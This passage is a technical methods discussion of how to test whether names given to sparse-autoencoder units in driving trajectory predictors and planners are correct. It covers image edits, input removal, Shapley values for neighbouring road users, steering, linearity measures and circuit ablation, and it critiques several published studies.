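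Misses can also mean that a name is too broad. Motzkus and Bernhard found several GTRS units that are active for a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Each would miss many cars that the others respond to. In an SAE with a TopK step, a unit can also drop to zero because enough other units had larger values, which is most likely in busy scenes, so it helps to record the unit's value before that step as well.

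The top scenes can't reveal misses, since the unit is active in all of them. In the clustering by Gagvani and colleagues, all 50 top scenes of the right-turn cluster had the instruction "right", yet the procedure assigned about 14% of right-turn scenes to other clusters. At the loosest threshold, 238 of the dictionary's 258 units merged into one cluster, and all 50 of its top scenes had the instruction "straight". Someone who looked only at those scenes would have named the whole cluster "driving straight".

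In the top scenes of the left-turn cluster, the vehicle was about one standard deviation slower than average and braked two standard deviations more. The name "waiting to turn left" therefore fits the cluster at least as well as "left turn", and deciding between them requires testing left turns at normal speed.

### Near-identical scenes from one log

As with probes, the new scenes have to come from new logs. Otherwise a unit that has memorised one recording of a roundabout would pass as a "roundabout" unit, because it is also active in the other frames of that recording.

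Even with new logs, neighbouring frames add little evidence. If each log contributes $m$ frames and the results within a log have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example above, the rule and the unit agree in 72% of scenes. If the 1,000 scenes are 20 frames from each of 50 logs and $\rho$ is 0.8, they are worth about 62 independent scenes, and the standard error of the 72% is 5.7 percentage points instead of 1.4. A simple precaution when choosing a name is to allow only one top scene per log. Unit 23899 would then have had a single top scene, and nobody would have mistaken it for a general concept.

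### Changing one cue and keeping the rest

Counting activations can't separate two cues that nearly always occur together, such as a car ahead and a traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard associate unit 58 of the GTRS SAE with a car ahead, but the unit also influences the planner's traffic-light score. To find out which cue the unit responds to, an experimenter has to remove the car and keep the light, then remove the light and keep the car.

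If $x$ is the original scene and $x'$ the same scene with one cue changed, the response of unit $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i = z_i(x') - z_i(x)$$

Dividing a unit's response by its standard deviation over many scenes makes the responses of different units comparable. The experimenter can delete a car from a trajectory predictor's input by leaving it out, but for a planner that uses camera images, the car has to be edited out of the picture, which is much harder to do cleanly.

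Motzkus and Bernhard also use relevance maps, which trace a unit's contribution to the score back to the pixels, as evidence for names. They warn that these maps can mislead. A unit may represent something without a location, such as lighting or weather, or it may depend on the vehicle's own motion rather than the image. In GTRS, the image network also produces high relevance near the centre of the picture, which can hide the real signal. A map can suggest which cue to change, but evaluators still have to change the cue to test whether the unit responds to it.

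### How much of the variation comes from the image

Before testing whether each unit responds to the cue it is named after, one can check whether the units depend on the image at all. Gagvani and colleagues did this because the units might just repeat the route instruction and past motion, which the planner also receives as inputs.

They took 9,000 validation images and ran the planner six times on each, with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. One history was a stopped vehicle and the other a vehicle driving steadily at 5.96 m/s (about 21 km/h), the median speed of the moving vehicles. They then used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to split the variation in the resulting 54,000 sets of unit values into seven parts:

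| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image | 14.3% |
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Instruction and history together | 16.9% |
| Image and instruction together | 7.2% |
| Image and history together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

Each of the first three rows measures how much the average unit values change when only that row's input changes. The other rows are interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a unit has the value 4 for a red light with the instruction "straight", and 0 for a red light with "right" or a green light with either instruction. The image, the instruction and their interaction then each account for a third of its variation. So the image alone can account for only a third of a unit's variation even when the unit is active only for red lights.

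The rows that involve the image add up to 32.8%, so the units don't merely copy the other inputs. It is less certain that the units combine visual evidence with the instruction and the motion history. Gagvani and colleagues infer this from the interactions, but their SAE would create interactions even if the planner only added the inputs together. The SAE rescales the activations to a fixed length and keeps only the 24 largest unit values, so an image that strengthens one unit can weaken others or push them out.

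The shares also depend on the chosen inputs. The experiment weights the three instructions equally, which raises the instruction's share because the vehicle goes straight in most of the dataset's scenes. Adding a motion history at motorway speed could raise the motion history's share. The image's share includes the effect of anything that differs between two pictures, including the weather and the time of day.

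The most important limitation for checking names is that the shares are totals over all units. A few units might depend almost entirely on the image while the rest don't depend on it. Calculating the shares for each unit would be more useful here, because a unit called "red light" has the wrong name if its variation comes mostly from the motion history.

### Editing the camera image

Gagvani and colleagues then changed individual cues. For each of 1,000 scenes, a detector listed the visible objects and a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, proposed at most one edit from a fixed list. An image editor made the edits. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 95 in which a red light turned green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. The researchers reran the planner on each edited image with the same instruction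 and past motion, and recorded how each unit changed.

In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a small set of units, and the planner stopped instead of driving on. In another, adding a stop sign changed a different set of units and shortened the planned path. Only the image differed, so something in the image caused these changes.

It doesn't follow that the units represent red lights or stop signs. The examples show the five units that changed most, and in a dictionary of 384 units, some will always change most, whatever the edit. It would be more convincing to select the units on half of the edited scenes and measure their response on the other half. The edits also need to separate the intended name from its rivals. For a unit that becomes more active when a light turns red, three possible names predict different responses:

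| Edit | "Red light" | "Reason to stop" | "Edited picture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light turns red | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Red light turns green | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Add a stop sign | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Repaint a parked car | No change | No change | Rises |

The last column matters because image editors change more than they are asked to. Gagvani and colleagues show an edit that put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. A unit that responded to this edit might be responding to the sign, the missing cars or the distortion. Repainting an irrelevant object, or running the editor without asking for a change, measures how much of the response comes from the editor itself.

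Even a flawless edit can create a situation that rarely occurs. If the edit changes only the traffic light in the image from green to red, the cars ahead are still driving and the cross traffic is still waiting. A unit that normally responds to several signs of a red light together may then respond only weakly.

Another failure case they list is a clearly visible stop sign that barely shortened the planned path. They attribute this to the editing procedure, and such cases are among their reasons for concentrating on edits that should make the vehicle stop, where the effects were strongest. But the edit may have been sound, and the planner may have failed to respond to the sign. Excluding edits because the planner didn't react would remove the failures that the test is supposed to find. The experimenter should judge the quality of an edit from the picture alone, before seeing the planner's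 output.

### Removing an input

A cruder test is to remove a whole input. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the backward-facing camera from the planner iPad, no unit changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the prediction to that camera, so small changes to its picture had no measurable effect on the output. They conclude that developers could either leave the camera out or train the planner in a way that forces it to use it.

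This negative result is stronger evidence than most positive ones. If someone had named a unit "vehicle approaching from behind" because of its top scenes, the name would now be wrong unless another camera shows the vehicle. A positive result is harder to interpret, since units may change simply because a missing camera is an unusual input.

Removing the information from every path through the model is also important. For example, *CogSig-Mamba* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a predictor that divides five seconds of past motion into one-second windows and tags three of them as evidence for its prediction. Removing a tagged window moved the predicted endpoint by 4.55 m on average, compared with 0.46 m for an untagged one. The preprint calls the explanations causally validated on this basis.

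The difference largely follows from the network's design. The part of the network that uses the windows gives untagged ones almost no weight, so deleting them there can have little effect. According to the preprint, the test sets a window's features to zero only in that part. A separate encoder reads all five seconds and passes its result directly to the final prediction, so the predictor could rely on the untagged seconds without the test detecting it. A fairer test would remove each second from both paths.

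### Shapley values for neighbours

For concepts such as "yielding" or "following", the important inputs are the other road users. To measure how much each one contributes, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's payoff among its members. The Shapley value of input $j$ is the average change in the payoff when $j$ joins a subset $S$ of the other inputs:

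$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and the value function $v(S)$ is the payoff when the model receives only the inputs in $S$. Makansi and colleagues base $v$ on the prediction error, so an input gets credit for reducing that error.

Suppose a predictor has two inputs, a car's past motion and one neighbour. Its error is 12 m with neither input, 2 m with only the past motion, 11 m with only the neighbour and 1.4 m with both. The past motion reduces the error by 10 m if it is added first and by 9.6 m if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9.8 m. The neighbour reduces the error by 1 m or 0.6 m, so its Shapley value is 0.8 m. The two values add up to the full reduction of 10.6 m.

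A neural network needs some input in place of whatever is left out, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In a model like Wayformer, whose coordinates are centred on the predicted car, setting a neighbour's coordinates to zero would put it on top of that car rather than remove it. Makansi and colleagues cut the connection between the neighbour and the predicted road user, so the model computed its prediction as if the neighbour weren't there. They replaced the past motion with that of a road user standing still. As a check, they also replaced neighbours with random ones from other recordings, averaged over several replacements, and reached the same conclusions.

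Since each scene has different neighbours, Makansi and colleagues took the highest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. The average was close to zero on two popular datasets of mostly pedestrian motion and on nuScenes, a driving dataset. A random road user inserted into the scene scored about as high as the real neighbours. But the neighbours clearly contributed on recordings of professional basketball games. When all neighbours were removed, the error of the predictor Trajectron++ stayed at 0.49 m on nuScenes but rose by 36% on the basketball data. The same architecture can therefore learn to use neighbours if doing so improves its predictions on the training data.

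Their scores cover past motion and neighbours but not the road layout, although Motzkus and colleagues mention the road in their summary of this work. The scores also measure how much an input improves accuracy rather than how much it changes the prediction, so a neighbour that shifts the predicted path by three metres without making it more accurate gets a score near zero. A value function based on how far the prediction moves would be better for testing a concept, because a unit can faithfully represent an influence that makes the forecast worse.

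### Helpful and harmful neighbours in newer models

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the analysis with five newer predictors. Their value function is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives the recorded path a high probability. They call neighbours that improve the prediction "Super Agents" and those that worsen it "Confounding Agents". Then they measured the minADE without neighbours, with all of them and with only the helpful ones. The last column below gives the share of the helpful neighbours' gain that disappears when the other neighbours are present:

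| Predictor and dataset | No neighbours | All | Only helpful ones | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 m | 1.053 m | 0.961 m | 59% |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 m | 0.948 m | 0.882 m | 46% |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 m | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 3% |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 m | 0.673 m | 0.667 m | 3% |
| BeTop, Waymo | 1.221 m | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 25% |

All five predictors use their neighbours. Removing the neighbours raises the error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes and by 24% to 28% on Waymo. Jost and colleagues write that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out. This fits the two nuScenes models, especially on negative log-likelihood, where they lose 67% and 75% of the gain. It doesn't fit MTR and EDA, which lose almost nothing. The lost gain is probably also an overestimate. Jost and colleagues use the recorded path both to decide which neighbours are helpful and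 to measure the error, so some neighbours count as helpful by luck.

Their consistency results are more worrying for concept names. Five QEANet networks trained with different random seeds agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on which neighbours were helpful. Repeating the analysis on a single network gave consistent answers, so the disagreement comes from training. Some of it may be harmless, because most neighbours could have effects so small that their sign is nearly random. Weighting each neighbour by the size of its effect would show whether the networks also disagree about the important ones.

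Jost and colleagues compared the results for MTR with the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Neighbours that people had marked as influencing the driver were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and the other neighbours did not differ from chance. Adding a module that compresses the information about neighbours lowered the error of MTR and EDA, but the networks still disagreed.

### When an "interaction" concept is suspect

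If removing the neighbours from the input doesn't change a model's predictions, a unit called "yielding to the car on the right" can't be making those predictions depend on that car. The scenes that activate the unit most may still seem to fit its name, because a car that yields has usually begun to brake, and its past motion shows the braking. The unit may just represent "slowing down near an intersection".

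To check whether a unit named "yielding to another car" responds to that car, the experimenter deletes the car from the scene, keeps the past motion of the predicted car, and measures the unit's activation and the model's prediction. If the activation stays the same, the unit doesn't respond to the other car and needs a new name. If the activation drops to zero but the prediction stays the same, the name may be correct, but the model doesn't use the unit's information for its prediction in this scene. If both change, the name passes this first test, but the unit might still respond to any nearby car. The next step is to put the other car in a parking space, where nobody has to yield to it.

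When Roelofs and colleagues deleted neighbours that had not influenced the human driver, Wayformer's predictions changed, so the model does react to its neighbours. It could therefore contain real interaction concepts, but these may respond to cars that no driver would watch. Because the QEANet networks disagreed so much, a concept name that passes the test in one trained network needs testing again after retraining.

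### Agreement with human drivers

Some researchers check attributions by comparing them with how people drive. In *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed Shapley values for their predictor, DMTP, on the Waymo data. The map ranked highest, followed by traffic lights, neighbours and past motion. They write that this ranking matches human driving, and they take this as a sign that the model has learned the correct meaning of its inputs.

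But a ranking can resemble how people drive and still be wrong about the model. Makansi and colleagues found nearly the reverse for their predictors, with past motion ranked far above the neighbours. That ranking also sounds reasonable, since a driver expects a car at 50 km/h to keep moving. The two studies used different models and data, so both may be correct. But if people can find a human reason for either ranking, we can't use agreement with human driving to determine which one describes a given model.

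Past motion ranks last, according to Liu and colleagues, because it becomes redundant once the model has the map. However, a map doesn't contain the car's speed, so it can't fully replace past motion. How they combine scenes may also affect the ranking. They take the highest value in each scene before averaging for neighbours and traffic lights, but average directly for the map and past motion, which favours neighbours and traffic lights.

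They also report evidence that doesn't depend on intuition. Leaving out the map module raised the model's error from 0.85 to 1.25, more than leaving out any other part of the scene encoder. This supports the importance of the map, although a model without the module is a different network.

The random-weights control for probes would also work here. If the map still ranked first with random weights, the ranking would reflect the method or the data more than what DMTP learned. Another test would use scenes where a driver and the model might rely on different cues, such as a car turning where the map shows only a straight lane. The ranking implies that the prediction should follow the lane more than the car's motion, and a few hundred such scenes would be enough to check whether it does.

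## Whether changing a concept changes the prediction as its name implies

A unit can respond to every car ahead without affecting the predicted path. To test whether it has an effect, an experimenter keeps the scene fixed, changes the unit's value, and compares the new prediction with the original.

### Ablation, activation patching and steering

The experimenter first chooses a number $f$ that summarises the output, such as the final heading of the top-1 trajectory or the score of one candidate. Let $z^{(s)}$ be the unit values in scene $s$, and let $z^{(s)}_{i \leftarrow c}$ be the same values with unit $i$ set to $c$. The average effect of the unit on $f$ over $N$ scenes is

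$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \Big[ f\big(z^{(s)}_{i \leftarrow c}\big) - f\big(z^{(s)}\big) \Big]$$

The interventions differ in the value of $c$:

- Ablation uses zero or the unit's average value over many scenes.
- Activation patching uses the value that the unit had in another scene, for example one with a car ahead. Some researchers also use this name for ablation to the average.
- Steering uses the unit's own value plus or minus a chosen amount. Gagvani and colleagues set $c = \max(0, z_i + \alpha s_i)$, where $s_i$ is usually the unit's standard deviation when it is active and $\alpha$ is 0.5, 1 or 2.

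The choice can change the result completely. Suppose the predicted distance is 10 m times the unit's value, and the unit has the values 2, 3 and 4 in three scenes:

| Replacement value | Average change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −30 m | 30 m |
| The unit's average, 3 | 0 m | 6.7 m |
| The value from one of the other scenes | 0 m | 13.3 m |

Setting the unit to zero measures its whole contribution, including the part that is the same in every scene. The other two replacements measure only the part that varies. Their average change is zero because increases and decreases cancel out, so an evaluation should also report the absolute change. The absolute change alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the path became longer or shorter.

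The runs with and without the altered unit should both use the SAE's reconstruction. If the experimenter instead compares the altered prediction with the unmodified model's, the difference includes the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the effect of the unit.

### Four requirements for a pass

A change in the prediction isn't enough to confirm a name. For a unit called "left turn", the intervention should meet four requirements:

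1. **Right direction.** Raising the unit turns the predicted path to the left, and lowering it makes left turns weaker or less likely.
2. **Dose.** A larger increase turns the path further, at least until it reaches a full left turn.
3. **Selectivity.** Properties that the name doesn't mention change little. A car has to slow down to turn, but the unit shouldn't make cars brake on a straight road.
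4. **Comparison with random directions.** The unit turns the path further to the left than a random change of equal size does.

The last requirement is necessary because almost any large enough change to the activations alters the prediction. Raising a unit by $\delta$ moves the activations by $\delta$ times the unit's direction in the SAE's decoder, so the experimenter can calculate the size of this move and make moves of the same size in, say, 99 random directions. If none of them turns the path as far left as the unit does, a result like this would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The directions of other SAE units provide a harder comparison, because the activations may never vary along a random direction and the later layers may barely respond to it.

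A steady dose response is weak evidence without a comparison to random directions. For small changes, a neural network's output changes almost linearly in most directions, so a random direction will often produce a steadily growing effect too.

### The "left turn" unit in Wayformer

Motzkus and colleagues steered unit 6958 of their Wayformer SAE, which they had named "left turn" after the scenes that activated it most. When they raised its value in random scenes, the predicted paths shifted towards a left turn regardless of the scenario. These examples are evidence that steering the unit moves the prediction in the direction its name implies.

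The measurement over the whole dataset tells us less. Motzkus and colleagues set the unit to several different values and computed the minADE between the original top-1 trajectory and the altered predictions. Unit 6958 caused a much larger deviation than the other units they tested, which they take as confirmation of its influence on steering direction. But minADE measures how far the path moved, not whether it moved left. Suppose the original path runs through (5, 0), (10, 0) and (15, 0), in metres:

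| Path after steering | Distance from the original path | Final heading |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left: (5, 0), (10, 1), (12, 4) | 2.0 m | 56° to the left |
| Turns right: (5, 0), (10, −1), (12, −4) | 2.0 m | 56° to the right |
| Brakes: (5, 0), (9, 0), (10, 0) | 2.0 m | Straight ahead |

A signed alternative is the change in the average final heading. If $\theta_m$ is the angle of the last segment of mode $m$, positive to the left of the car's current heading, and $\hat{\theta}_m$ and $\hat{\pi}_m$ are the values after steering, then

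$$\Delta\theta = \sum_m \hat{\pi}_m \hat{\theta}_m - \sum_m \pi_m \theta_m$$

The change in average heading, $\Delta\theta$, also captures changes in the probabilities. If the model gives "straight" (0°) a probability of 0.7 and "left" (60°) 0.3, the average heading is 18°. If steering changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the average becomes 48°, so $\Delta\theta$ is 30° to the left. The minADE, however, is zero because the old top-1 path is still among the predictions. For cars that barely move, the heading is unreliable, so the final sideways displacement is a better measure.

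The published deviations are measured against the unmodified Wayformer, so they also include the SAE's own error. Inserting the SAE without steering already gives a minADE of 0.263 m. The comparison with other units also has a weakness, because the same replacement value may be ordinary for one unit and far outside the normal range for another.

The paths turned left in every scenario, which may even count against the unit. A good predictor shouldn't predict a left turn on a road without one, so either the unit overrides the map or its value was unnaturally high. In an example from Taş and Wagner, by contrast, raising a car's speed before a predicted right turn changed its route to another that still followed the lanes.

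### Why three measures of linearity disagree

Taş and Wagner studied dose more closely. They added their speed vector to RedMotion's activations at different strengths $\tau$ and recorded how much the predicted speed changed, within a range of −50% to +50%. They also built the vector in other ways, for example with an SAE, or with a Koopman autoencoder, which learns to represent activations so that they change linearly from one time step to the next. Three measures describe how straight the resulting curves are:

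| How the speed vector was built | Pearson correlation | $R^2$ | Straightness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| SAE with 128 units | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SAE with convolutional layers | 0.986 | 0.383 | 0.991 |
| Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

The Koopman vector has a perfect straightness index but a negative $R^2$. Taş and Wagner attribute the low $R^2$ to the vector's scale, since it needs values of $\tau$ about 100 times smaller than the SAE vector does to produce the same changes in speed.

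Scale wouldn't matter if $R^2$ compared the data with the best-fitting line. It would then equal the square of the Pearson correlation, which is 0.982 for the Koopman vector. The published values instead fit a comparison with one fixed line, on which a $\tau$ of 1 changes the speed by 1%. The SAE vector happens to follow this line closely, since a $\tau$ of −50 reduces the speed by roughly 50%. For the Koopman vector, a $\tau$ of −0.5 has about the same effect. A perfectly linear vector with that scale would have an $R^2$ of only

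$$1 - \frac{\sum (100\tau - \tau)^2}{\sum (100\tau)^2} = 1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$$

Dividing the vector by 100 would fix this without changing anything about the concept.

The straightness index, which comes from research on the paths of animals, divides the distance between the two ends of a curve by the length of the curve. Taş and Wagner write that the range of $\tau$ doesn't affect it. If they computed it from the plotted values, however, the range does matter. The Koopman curve is about 1 wide and 100 high, and any curve of that shape that only rises has an index of at least

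$$\frac{\sqrt{1^2 + 100^2}}{1 + 100} \approx 0.99$$

Its score of 1.000 is therefore almost automatic. The convolutional SAE needs an unusually wide range of $\tau$, which may explain why its index is higher than the plain SAE's even though its Pearson correlation is lower.

The Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale, and it is similar for all four vectors. Using the SAE instead of plain PCA raises it only from 0.988 to 0.993. The choice of layer makes a larger difference. When Taş and Wagner built the SAE vector from the first of RedMotion's three motion modules instead of the last, the correlation fell to 0.959.

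The vector passes the dose requirement if the predicted speed rises with every increase in $\tau$, even if the curve bends, because the name "speed" doesn't imply a linear relationship. Linearity is mainly useful for precise changes, such as slowing a predicted car by exactly 20%.

### Less linear control where the probe was less accurate

Taş and Wagner argue that precise control requires activations in which the classes are easy to separate. As evidence, they point to the two RedMotion models whose speed probes differed so much in accuracy, and compare their speed vectors from plain PCA:

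| Training data | Accuracy of the speed probe | Pearson correlation | $R^2$ | Straightness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.945 | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.753 | 0.877 | 0.275 | 0.891 |

All three measures are lower for the Argoverse model, including the Pearson correlation, so scale can't be the only reason. But these are only two models, and they differ in more than probe accuracy. The Argoverse vector runs from low to moderate speed because the usual one, from low to high speed, didn't work well. It also can't reduce the predicted speed by more than 3%, so Taş and Wagner centred the range of $\tau$ instead of the range of speed changes. Some of the drop in linearity may therefore come from measuring a different part of the curve.

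About half of the road users in Argoverse are stationary and can't slow down, which might explain both the weak braking and some of the probe's errors. One could properly test the link between probe accuracy and control by training many models on the same data and checking whether those with better probes also have straighter curves.

### Good control without separate concepts

The speed vector could pass the dose requirement without representing speed in particular. The plain PCA vectors for speed and acceleration are only 11.5° apart, whereas two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are almost always between 75° and 105° apart, so the similarity is not due to chance. Because the cosine of 11.5° is 0.98, adding a speed vector of length 1 moves the activations by 0.98 along the acceleration vector and by only 0.20 at right angles to it.

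Taş and Wagner expected this similarity, since both vectors lead to faster motion. But it means the model may barely distinguish the two directions named "speed" and "acceleration". The SAE vectors, which gave the most linear control, are even closer together, at 9.5°.

A better choice of output, such as distance travelled over time, could show whether the two vectors have different effects. Take a car that the model expects to drive at a constant 10 m/s. Raising its speed by 20% and giving it an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² both take it 60 m in five seconds, so the average speed is the same. After one second, though, the faster car has travelled 12 m and the accelerating one 10.4 m. If both control vectors produce the same distance curve, they control a single concept that could be called "more motion".

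The direction vector, which points from left turns to right turns, isn't independent of speed either. It is 122.6° from the speed vector, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90° apart. Moving one unit towards "right" therefore also moves 0.54 units towards low speed, and moving towards "left" also moves towards high speed. These side effects occur in an example from Taş and Wagner, where a car turning left sped up when they strengthened "left" and became stationary when they strongly applied "right".

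They suggest that drivers accelerate out of a curve, and that "right" cancelled the left turn in the car's past motion until the car seemed to be standing still. The angle is a simpler explanation, but one example isn't enough to show which is correct. Either way, the direction vector isn't selective enough.

### Steering and image edits in the Purdue planner

Gagvani and colleagues, who work at Purdue University, turned most of these requirements into numbers. For each SAE unit of their planner, they took the 64 scenes in which it was most active, raised its value in steps, and recorded six statistics, including braking, curvature and the signed sideways displacement at the end of the path. They then multiplied four quantities for each unit and statistic:

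- the size of the effect at the strongest dose, in standard deviations of the statistic;
- monotonicity, the rank correlation between dose and response;
- consistency, the share of scenes in which the response clearly follows the average direction;
- selectivity, the statistic's share of the unit's total effect on all six.

Unit 137 was the best unit for braking. At the strongest dose it raised braking by 0.715 standard deviations, with a monotonicity of 0.941, a consistency of 1.000 and a selectivity of 0.715. The product of these four numbers is 0.48. If a unit affected all six statistics equally, its selectivity would be 0.17, so unit 137 is fairly specific to braking.

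These are the best values among 340 active units, and Gagvani and colleagues selected the unit on the same scenes they used to score it, so new scenes would probably give a lower score. They also report no comparison with random directions. Unit 137 belongs to the cluster whose top scenes show fast driving straight ahead. Someone who named it after that cluster might call it "fast driving", yet raising it makes the vehicle brake. The unit may represent a reason to slow down that mostly matters at high speed, or braking may just have more room to increase when the vehicle is moving fast.

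Another test compares steering with the same study's image edits. If a unit becomes more active when a green light turns red, and the planner uses it to stop, then raising the unit's activation directly should increase braking. For the units that responded most to a red light, an added stop sign or an added pedestrian, Gagvani and colleagues plotted the response to the edit against the steering effect on braking. The response and the steering effect had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was $r = 0.172$.

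They describe the alignment as consistently positive but moderate in size, and write that some visually responsive units don't clearly affect braking. The alignment is weaker than that. Guessing would get 50% of the signs right, and the square of 0.172 is 0.03, so a unit's response to the edits accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Knowing how strongly a unit responds to red lights therefore hardly helps an engineer predict what raising that unit will do.

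This doesn't prove that the planner doesn't use these units. The experiment steers each unit in the scenes where it is already most active, and for a "red light" unit those are probably scenes in which the vehicle is stopped or braking. If so, raising the unit can't add much braking. A better test would take the edited scenes, set the unit back to its green-light value, and check whether the vehicle drives on.

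A unit's activation in ordinary scenes doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering it either. Gagvani and colleagues also correlated each unit's activation in these scenes with five of the six statistics (all but acceleration), then checked whether steering changed each statistic in the direction the correlation implied. For 270 units, the directions matched in 59.7% of cases for sideways displacement and 56.7% for braking, but only 40.3% for curvature. So raising the value of a unit that is more active on tightly curved paths is slightly more likely to straighten the path than to bend it further.

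### The "car ahead" circuit in GTRS

GTRS has a separate scoring head for each driving rule, so an experimenter can see which scores a unit influences. Motzkus and Bernhard call the resulting map from units to heads a circuit. Because ablating every unit in every scene would take too long, they begin with an estimate based on the gradient. For head $h$ and unit $i$, it is

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

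where $\bar{z}_i$ is the unit's average value. This approximates how much the score would change if the unit returned to its average. For the most promising units, Motzkus and Bernhard then carry out the ablation and measure

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z) - f_h(z_{i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i})\big|\Big]$$

Finally, they keep the links whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the strongest one for the same head.

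The estimate can miss a unit whose effect has levelled off. If a score is $\max(0, 1 - z_i)$ and the unit's value $z_i$ is 2, a small change in $z_i$ doesn't change the score, so the gradient and the estimate are zero. But setting the unit to its average of 0.4 would raise the score from 0 to 0.6. Ablation would reveal this effect, but only if the estimate had selected the unit for testing.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to the units that are active when another vehicle is in front, using each unit's top ten scenes. The units influenced all the scoring heads, not just those for collisions. They explain this by noting that a leading car limits progress, shows a safe path along the lane, and often stops at traffic lights. These explanations are plausible, but Motzkus and Bernhard gave them after seeing the result. If any link can be explained this way, a test of selectivity can't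 fail. Experimenters should write down beforehand which scores the "car ahead" concept may affect.

The relative threshold also makes broad influence look more impressive. A head's strongest link always equals 100% of the maximum, so it stays in the circuit even if it is very weak. Reporting the size of the effect in points of the score would show whether it matters.

The most suspicious link is from unit 58 to traffic-light compliance, which Motzkus and Bernhard attribute to cars ahead and traffic lights occurring together in the training data. The ablation shows that the head's output depends on the unit, which a correlation between unit and score wouldn't show. It doesn't show whether unit 58 represents a car ahead, which the head uses as a shortcut, or represents intersections and has the wrong name.

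The circuit also depends on which candidate trajectories the planner is scoring. Motzkus and Bernhard first computed it for the top-scoring candidates, which avoid the leading car. When they repeated the analysis for forward trajectories likely to hit that car, the "car ahead" units had a much stronger effect on the two collision-related heads. They conclude that the model behaves as intended here.

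The pattern matches what the name implies, since a car ahead should matter more for a candidate that drives into it than for one that brakes. But $I_{h,i}$ is an absolute value, so it would be just as large if the units made collisions look safer. The sign of $\alpha_{h,i}$ could rule this out. Dividing the effect by $|z_i - \bar{z}_i|$ would also help, because the units may have more extreme values for colliding candidates, which would make returning them to the average a larger intervention.

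### When the intervention misleads

Even an intervention that meets all four requirements can show what a network can do rather than what it normally does. The most common reason is that the altered activations are outside their normal range. Gagvani and colleagues' steering runs this risk because it starts from scenes where a unit is already most active. If a unit's highest values are around 2.0 and its standard deviation is 0.4, the strongest dose raises it to 2.8, a value that may never occur in traffic.

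Activation patching with values from real scenes keeps each unit within its natural range, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. For example, a high value for "car ahead" may never occur with a high value for "empty road". Experimenters can report where the new value lies among the unit's natural values, and how far the altered activations are from the nearest activations the model produced without patching.

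Geng and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) on a subtler problem. Changing activations along a chosen direction can affect the output through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that normally has no influence on the behaviour.

A small example shows how. Let $h_1$ be 1 if there is a car ahead and 0 otherwise, and let the decoder ignore it. Let $h_2$ be 0 in all normal traffic, although the decoder would shorten the path by $10\,h_2$ metres if it ever changed. Someone tests the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ as "car ahead". It does separate the scenes: its value is 0 for an empty road, where $h$ is (0, 0), and 0.71 with a car ahead, where $h$ is (1, 0). Patching the value 0.71 into the empty road gives

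$$h = (0, 0) + 0.71\,v \approx (0.5,\; 0.5)$$

The predicted path becomes 5 m shorter, as the name implies, and a larger dose would shorten it further. But a real car ahead leaves $h_2$ at 0 and doesn't affect the path. The experimenter could discover the mistake by patching in all the activations from the scene with the car, which would leave the path unchanged. The same check works in a large network, where a direction's effect is suspect if patching in the full activations has a much smaller effect.

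Results also depend on the ablation method. Geng and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2024) as finding that this choice changes faithfulness scores. The problem they found with replacing signals with zeros in networks with known mechanisms also occurs in an ordinary language model. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other inputs and in 53.4% when they were zero.

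Zero is sometimes a better choice than the average, however. When Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for another task with altered versions, the worse circuit scored better in 33.9% of cases with average values and in 3.9% with zeros.

To find out why the score sometimes ranked the worse circuit higher, Geng and colleagues selected 100 cases where this happened and restored some of the model's original signals around both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the wrong ranking. In 60 of the cases, restoring about 5% of the replaced groups of connections was enough. The circuits themselves stayed the same, so replacing the signals around them at least partly caused the wrong rankings. Since Geng and colleagues chose the cases and searched for restorations that worked, the 96% isn't an estimate of how often this explanation holds in general.

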